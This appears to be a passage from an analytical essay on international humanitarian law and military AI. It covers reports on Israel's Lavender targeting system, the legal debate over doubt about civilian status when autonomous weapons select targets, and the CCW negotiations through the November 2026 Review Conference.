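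Human Rights Watch argues that rating a whole population creates a presumption that people are targets, when the law presumes that they are civilians. Scoring need not have this effect, because an army could rate everyone and still treat each person as a civilian until it had good independent evidence. The objection is much stronger if the score is the main evidence for an attack.

According to Ynetnews, the army approved extensive use of Lavender after the intelligence unit checked a random sample and concluded that the system was 90 per cent accurate. If that figure refers to the 37,000 people marked, about 3,700 of them were wrongly on the list. Lavender would still have passed Vestner's 80 per cent threshold. The figure is an average, so the error rate was probably higher among people just above the army's cut-off, and lowering the cut-off would have added more of these less certain cases.

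Human review could have caught some of these mistakes. But Outside the Beltway's *Israel Used AI Machine 'Lavender' To Target Hamas* quotes an officer from The Guardian's report who said they spent 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". +972 Magazine reports that for many months reviewers had to check only that the target was male. That check would remove women marked by mistake, but it would not distinguish male civilians from fighters.

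The Israeli military rejects this account. In a statement that The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024), the military denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", not a list of people confirmed as eligible for attack. It also said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definitions.

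The denial about prediction is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 presentation that Human Rights Watch examined. In it, the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or built on the same technology. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that outsiders cannot fully verify the reports without access to the systems. Both accounts of human review may be accurate, because the military describes what its directives require and the officers describe what they did.

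## Doubt about a target not yet known, and the limits proposed in Geneva

The officers who approved Lavender's targets had a particular person to consider, even if they spent only 20 seconds on each. A commander who activates an autonomous weapon does not know whom it will strike, because it attacks whoever fits its target profile, perhaps hours later and without anyone having to look at that person first.

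The argument from timing starts from the premise that IHL binds people, so the doubt that counts under Article 50(1) is the commander's. Unless the commander resolves that doubt in advance for everyone the weapon might strike, no human resolves it.

### Deciding earlier

Schmitt and Thurnher think commanders can resolve doubt about a target in advance. In 2013, they conceded that weapons were unlikely in the foreseeable future to make the subjective judgments IHL requires, including how much doubt makes an attack unreasonable. But they argued that people still make these judgments, only earlier.

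A person makes part of the judgment during programming, by setting the level of doubt at which the weapon will hold fire. Schmitt and Thurnher compare such settings to rules of engagement, the orders that tell soldiers when they may shoot, which are often stricter than the law. The decisive judgment is the commander's decision to send the weapon into battle. The commander has to understand the values built into the weapon's software as well as its range and blast radius. Whether the decision was reasonable depends on how much of the relevant information in that place the weapon could detect, how fast conditions were changing, and whether the settings allowed for the doubt present there.

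They admit that this reply weakens with time. The longer the weapon goes without a person adjusting its settings, the greater the risk of results the commander did not expect, and the less reasonable the decision to use it generally was. Their example is "pattern of life" analysis, the study of how people in an area usually move and behave, which goes out of date as habits change. Under water, or where the enemy jams radio signals, the launch is probably the last chance to adjust the settings.

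The ICRC points out that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike. Delay alone does not set these weapons apart, because other weapons can also strike long after launch. Schmitt and Thurnher mention a cruise missile with a range of up to 2,000 miles, but someone chose that missile's target. Similarly, an artillery officer who shells a trench does not know who is in it, but still chooses the trench and when to shell it.

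The ICRC therefore sets a demanding test. At activation, the user must judge every strike the weapon could make, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active, allowing for all reasonably foreseeable changes. This test depends on a disputed reading of "attack". Lawyers disagree about whether a weapon that strikes ten times carries out one attack or ten, and about when an attack begins. The ICRC treats each strike as a separate attack that begins at activation, mainly because only people can make the legal assessments and they can no longer do so after activation. This reasoning is partly circular. Still, Schmitt and Thurnher also treat the launch as decisive, so the two sides disagree mainly about how often a commander could pass the test.

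### Six hours over a town

A missile-defence gun on a warship passes this test easily. It fires at fast objects heading for the ship, and in open sea almost nothing fits that description except a missile or an attacking aircraft, so the captain does not need to know which missile will come. A missile does not become a civilian object in flight, so the captain's assessment from the morning will normally still be sound in the evening. The captain would have to reassess if the ship sailed under an air route.

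Suppose a commander sends a drone to attack armed men in a town over six hours. At noon, 57 of the 60 armed men there, or 95 per cent, are fighters, and the other 3 are civilians guarding their homes. By four o'clock, 30 of the fighters have left and 15 more civilians have taken up rifles to protect their shops. The drone's camera works as well as it did at noon, but only 27 of the 45 armed men now in the town, or 60 per cent, are fighters.

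A shorter mission would avoid much of this problem. A radio update would also help if someone was still watching the town and the signal got through. Requiring a higher confidence score for "armed" would not help, because the residents really are armed.

Part of the problem already existed at noon, when the commander chose armed men as the target profile. In doing so, the commander decided that no relevant doubt remained about any armed man in the town, including the three residents. The commander made this decision about a category, although Article 50(1) protects "a person". A soldier who met one of the residents in the doorway of his house might have hesitated.

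If the drone instead flew for ten minutes over a front-line trench occupied only by uniformed soldiers, the commander could be confident that nobody there was a civilian, and the doubt rule would not prevent the attack. But soldiers can surrender or be wounded within those ten minutes. The ICRC notes that a person's status can change within seconds, and that a wounded soldier may lie unconscious or gesture incoherently in pain. It warns that using swarms of such weapons that cannot recognise surrender or injury might amount to a denial of quarter (fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors). The doubt rule therefore supports limits on where and for how long a weapon may search for human targets. A complete ban on weapons that target people also needs other grounds, such as the protection of soldiers who are out of the fight (hors de combat).

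### Who verifies the man in the doorway

The ICRC expects the user to complete the legal assessment by the time of activation. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that one part of it, the duty under Article 57 to verify the target, cannot be completed by then. Sari divides verification into four elements: gathering information, assessing its reliability, determining the target's legal character and singling out the individual target. Because the duty concerns the actual person or object attacked, it continues until that target has been singled out. If the operator has chosen only a category of target and the weapon finds a member of that category, the singling out happens after activation.

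At noon, the commander classified armed men in the town as fighters, based on information about them in general. At four o'clock, the drone picks out the man in the doorway. Nobody has determined whether this particular man is a fighter, only that armed men in the town usually are. Sari adds that if verification is incomplete at activation, the proportionality assessment that depends on it is also incomplete.

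To close this gap, either a person must stay involved until the weapon has found its target, or the machine must carry out part of the verification. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, defends the second option. On this view, Article 57 requires an analysis but does not require human judgment in targeting decisions, and future weapons might do the analysis as well as people do, or better.

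Article 57 is an obstacle to this view because it addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Jensen could answer that people still plan the attack even when they leave the analysis to a weapon they have good reason to trust. That answer is plausible for checking whether an object is a tank, but much weaker for the man in the doorway, since the commander would need evidence that the weapon can tell a shopkeeper with a rifle from a fighter with one.

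### How far people may rely on machines

In November 2022, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) brought together 27 legal experts from governments, international organisations and universities to discuss such questions. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023) reports that they paid particular attention to the doubt rule. Most, if not all, of them agreed that engineers might be able to encode doubt in a weapon, but that the code should not replace a human evaluation. They saw such code as a fail-safe, "an additional layer of precision". On this view, a drone that holds fire when its confidence is low would be safer than one that does not, but its commander would have the same duties.

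States disagree about when the human evaluation must happen. One view at the workshop was that it must be reasonably close in time to the attack to remain valid. According to Bruun and colleagues, the United States and the United Kingdom argue that the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions do not prevent heavy reliance on autonomous functions, as long as decisions reflect human agency and people remain accountable. On this view, people may make the judgment well before the weapon engages its target if the technology and the circumstances allow. Bruun and colleagues observe that this position still needs a limit on how far in advance the judgment can be made.

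A related dispute concerns the ban on indiscriminate attacks, which requires attackers to direct each attack at a "specific military objective". Some lawyers think a class of targets is specific enough, while others insist on one particular target. If a class is enough, and "armed men" describes a class of lawful targets, the commander in the town has a target at noon. If the law requires one particular target, the commander has none until the drone finds someone.

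Some participants thought that the present limits on relying on machines come from the technology and not from the law. Better sensors and software would remove technical limits, but not a legal requirement that a person judge each case. The text of Article 50(1) does not settle whether there is such a requirement, because it does not specify who must resolve the doubt, or when.

### The limits the ICRC wants

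The ICRC derives its proposals from its test. A commander can judge every possible strike in advance only if few things can happen, so each limit removes some of the possibilities:

| Proposed limit | What it makes more predictable | Gun at sea | Drone over the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| No targeting of people | Whether the target is protected | Complies | Does not comply |
| Only military objectives by nature | Whether the target's status will change | Complies | Does not comply |
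| Use only where civilians are absent | Who else might trigger a strike or be harmed | Usually complies | Does not comply |
| Limits on duration, area and number of strikes | How much can change after activation | Depends on the settings | Six hours is probably too long |
| Supervision and a way to switch off | Whether a person can act on new information | Complies | Depends on the radio link |

Missiles, tanks, military radars and warships are military objectives by nature. Other objects, such as a hotel that temporarily houses troops, become lawful targets only through their location, purpose or use. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon set to attack a type of utility truck that enemy soldiers have taken over. Civilians may be fleeing in trucks of the same shape.

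The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) puts the two most important limits into treaty language. It would prohibit weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" and any others whose target profile represents people. A separate clause would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature. The paper also gives reasons that have little to do with doubt on the battlefield, including the risk that police forces or terrorists would use such weapons.

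The words about presence, proximity and contact resemble the ICRC's description of anti-personnel landmines, which it regards as rudimentary autonomous weapons. A mine explodes long after a soldier has laid it, and nobody checks who has stepped on it. States first tried restrictions, such as fencing and monitoring minefields, before a large majority of them banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 but left anti-vehicle mines legal. The comparison is stronger on timing than on accuracy, because a drone can sometimes tell a child from a soldier and a mine cannot.

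Schmitt and Thurnher object that if an autonomous weapon has better sensors than the available alternatives, banning it could leave commanders with weapons that kill more bystanders. They also accept that using an autonomous weapon is unlawful if a human-controlled one would cause less civilian harm without lowering the chance of success or putting its operator at significant risk. In the town, a commander with a remotely piloted drone and a reliable link would therefore have to use the drone if it could do the job with less harm to civilians.

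The Pentagon's 2012 directive, which Schmitt and Thurnher quote, allowed supervised autonomous weapons to defend bases and vehicles against sudden attacks, "with the exception of selecting humans as targets". Uses outside the directive's categories needed approval from senior officials. This restraint is much weaker than the ICRC's ban, because those officials could grant exceptions and a later government could rewrite the policy.

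### What the drafts contain

The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems has been working on a common text since 2024. Its *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, records wording on which the group had provisionally reached consensus. The text would prohibit using these weapons if their effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as international humanitarian law requires. It also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which includes having a human assess legal obligations and limiting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.

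The draft lists distinction, proportionality and precautions but has no clause on doubt. The omission makes little legal difference for parties to AP I, because the draft requires them to use the weapons in accordance with IHL and Article 50(1) already binds them. It matters more for the United States, which has not joined AP I. A doubt clause in a binding treaty would bind any state that joined the treaty, whether or not the rule is part of customary law.

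The December text would have reduced the need for such a clause by having states restrict the weapons to "military objects", a term that AP I does not use but that suggests things and not people. The ICRC reads this as a restriction to military objectives by nature and reports that the GGE's draft report of July 2026 no longer contained it. The July draft also did not prohibit weapons that target people. Neither of the clauses that the ICRC asked states to add mentions doubt, understandably, since a weapon that may never target people rarely raises doubt about whether its target is a civilian. If states reject the ban on weapons that target people, the case for an explicit doubt clause becomes stronger.

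The ICRC nonetheless considered the July draft a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. In early September, Arab News reported agreement on a text (*UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026).

Other governments have questioned whether new law is necessary. In a 2019 statement that Jensen quotes, the United Kingdom said that nobody had offered "clearly articulated empirical evidence" that existing regulation was inadequate. It argued that weapons unable to meet existing standards would remain unlawful to use. The ICRC agrees that existing law already rules out some autonomous weapons, but replies that states differ on what that law requires and that a treaty would give them a common answer. States disagree, for example, about how early a commander may make the judgment, and a treaty that only repeated the principle of distinction would not settle that dispute.

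### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide what the experts should do next. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the relevant committee, had proposed that states negotiate and complete a "draft protocol" by 2028, with fifteen days of talks in each of the two years. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that seven countries had jointly wanted a draft protocol a year earlier. Løvold presents the votes of 163 countries for a UN resolution on 29 October as evidence of broad support for international controls on these weapons.

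Support for a treaty was also wide at the conference itself. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour at the midpoint (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the CCW works by consensus, and the United States was among the states that opposed a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, according to the Swissinfo report quoted in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026).

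The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November with a weaker mandate. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, said the mandate was "to begin drafting an instrument" to regulate the use of these weapons, and called it a significant step forward. Campaigners called the result the lowest common denominator. According to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the experts will continue drafting until 2028, and the conference left it to them to recommend whether the document should be legally binding.
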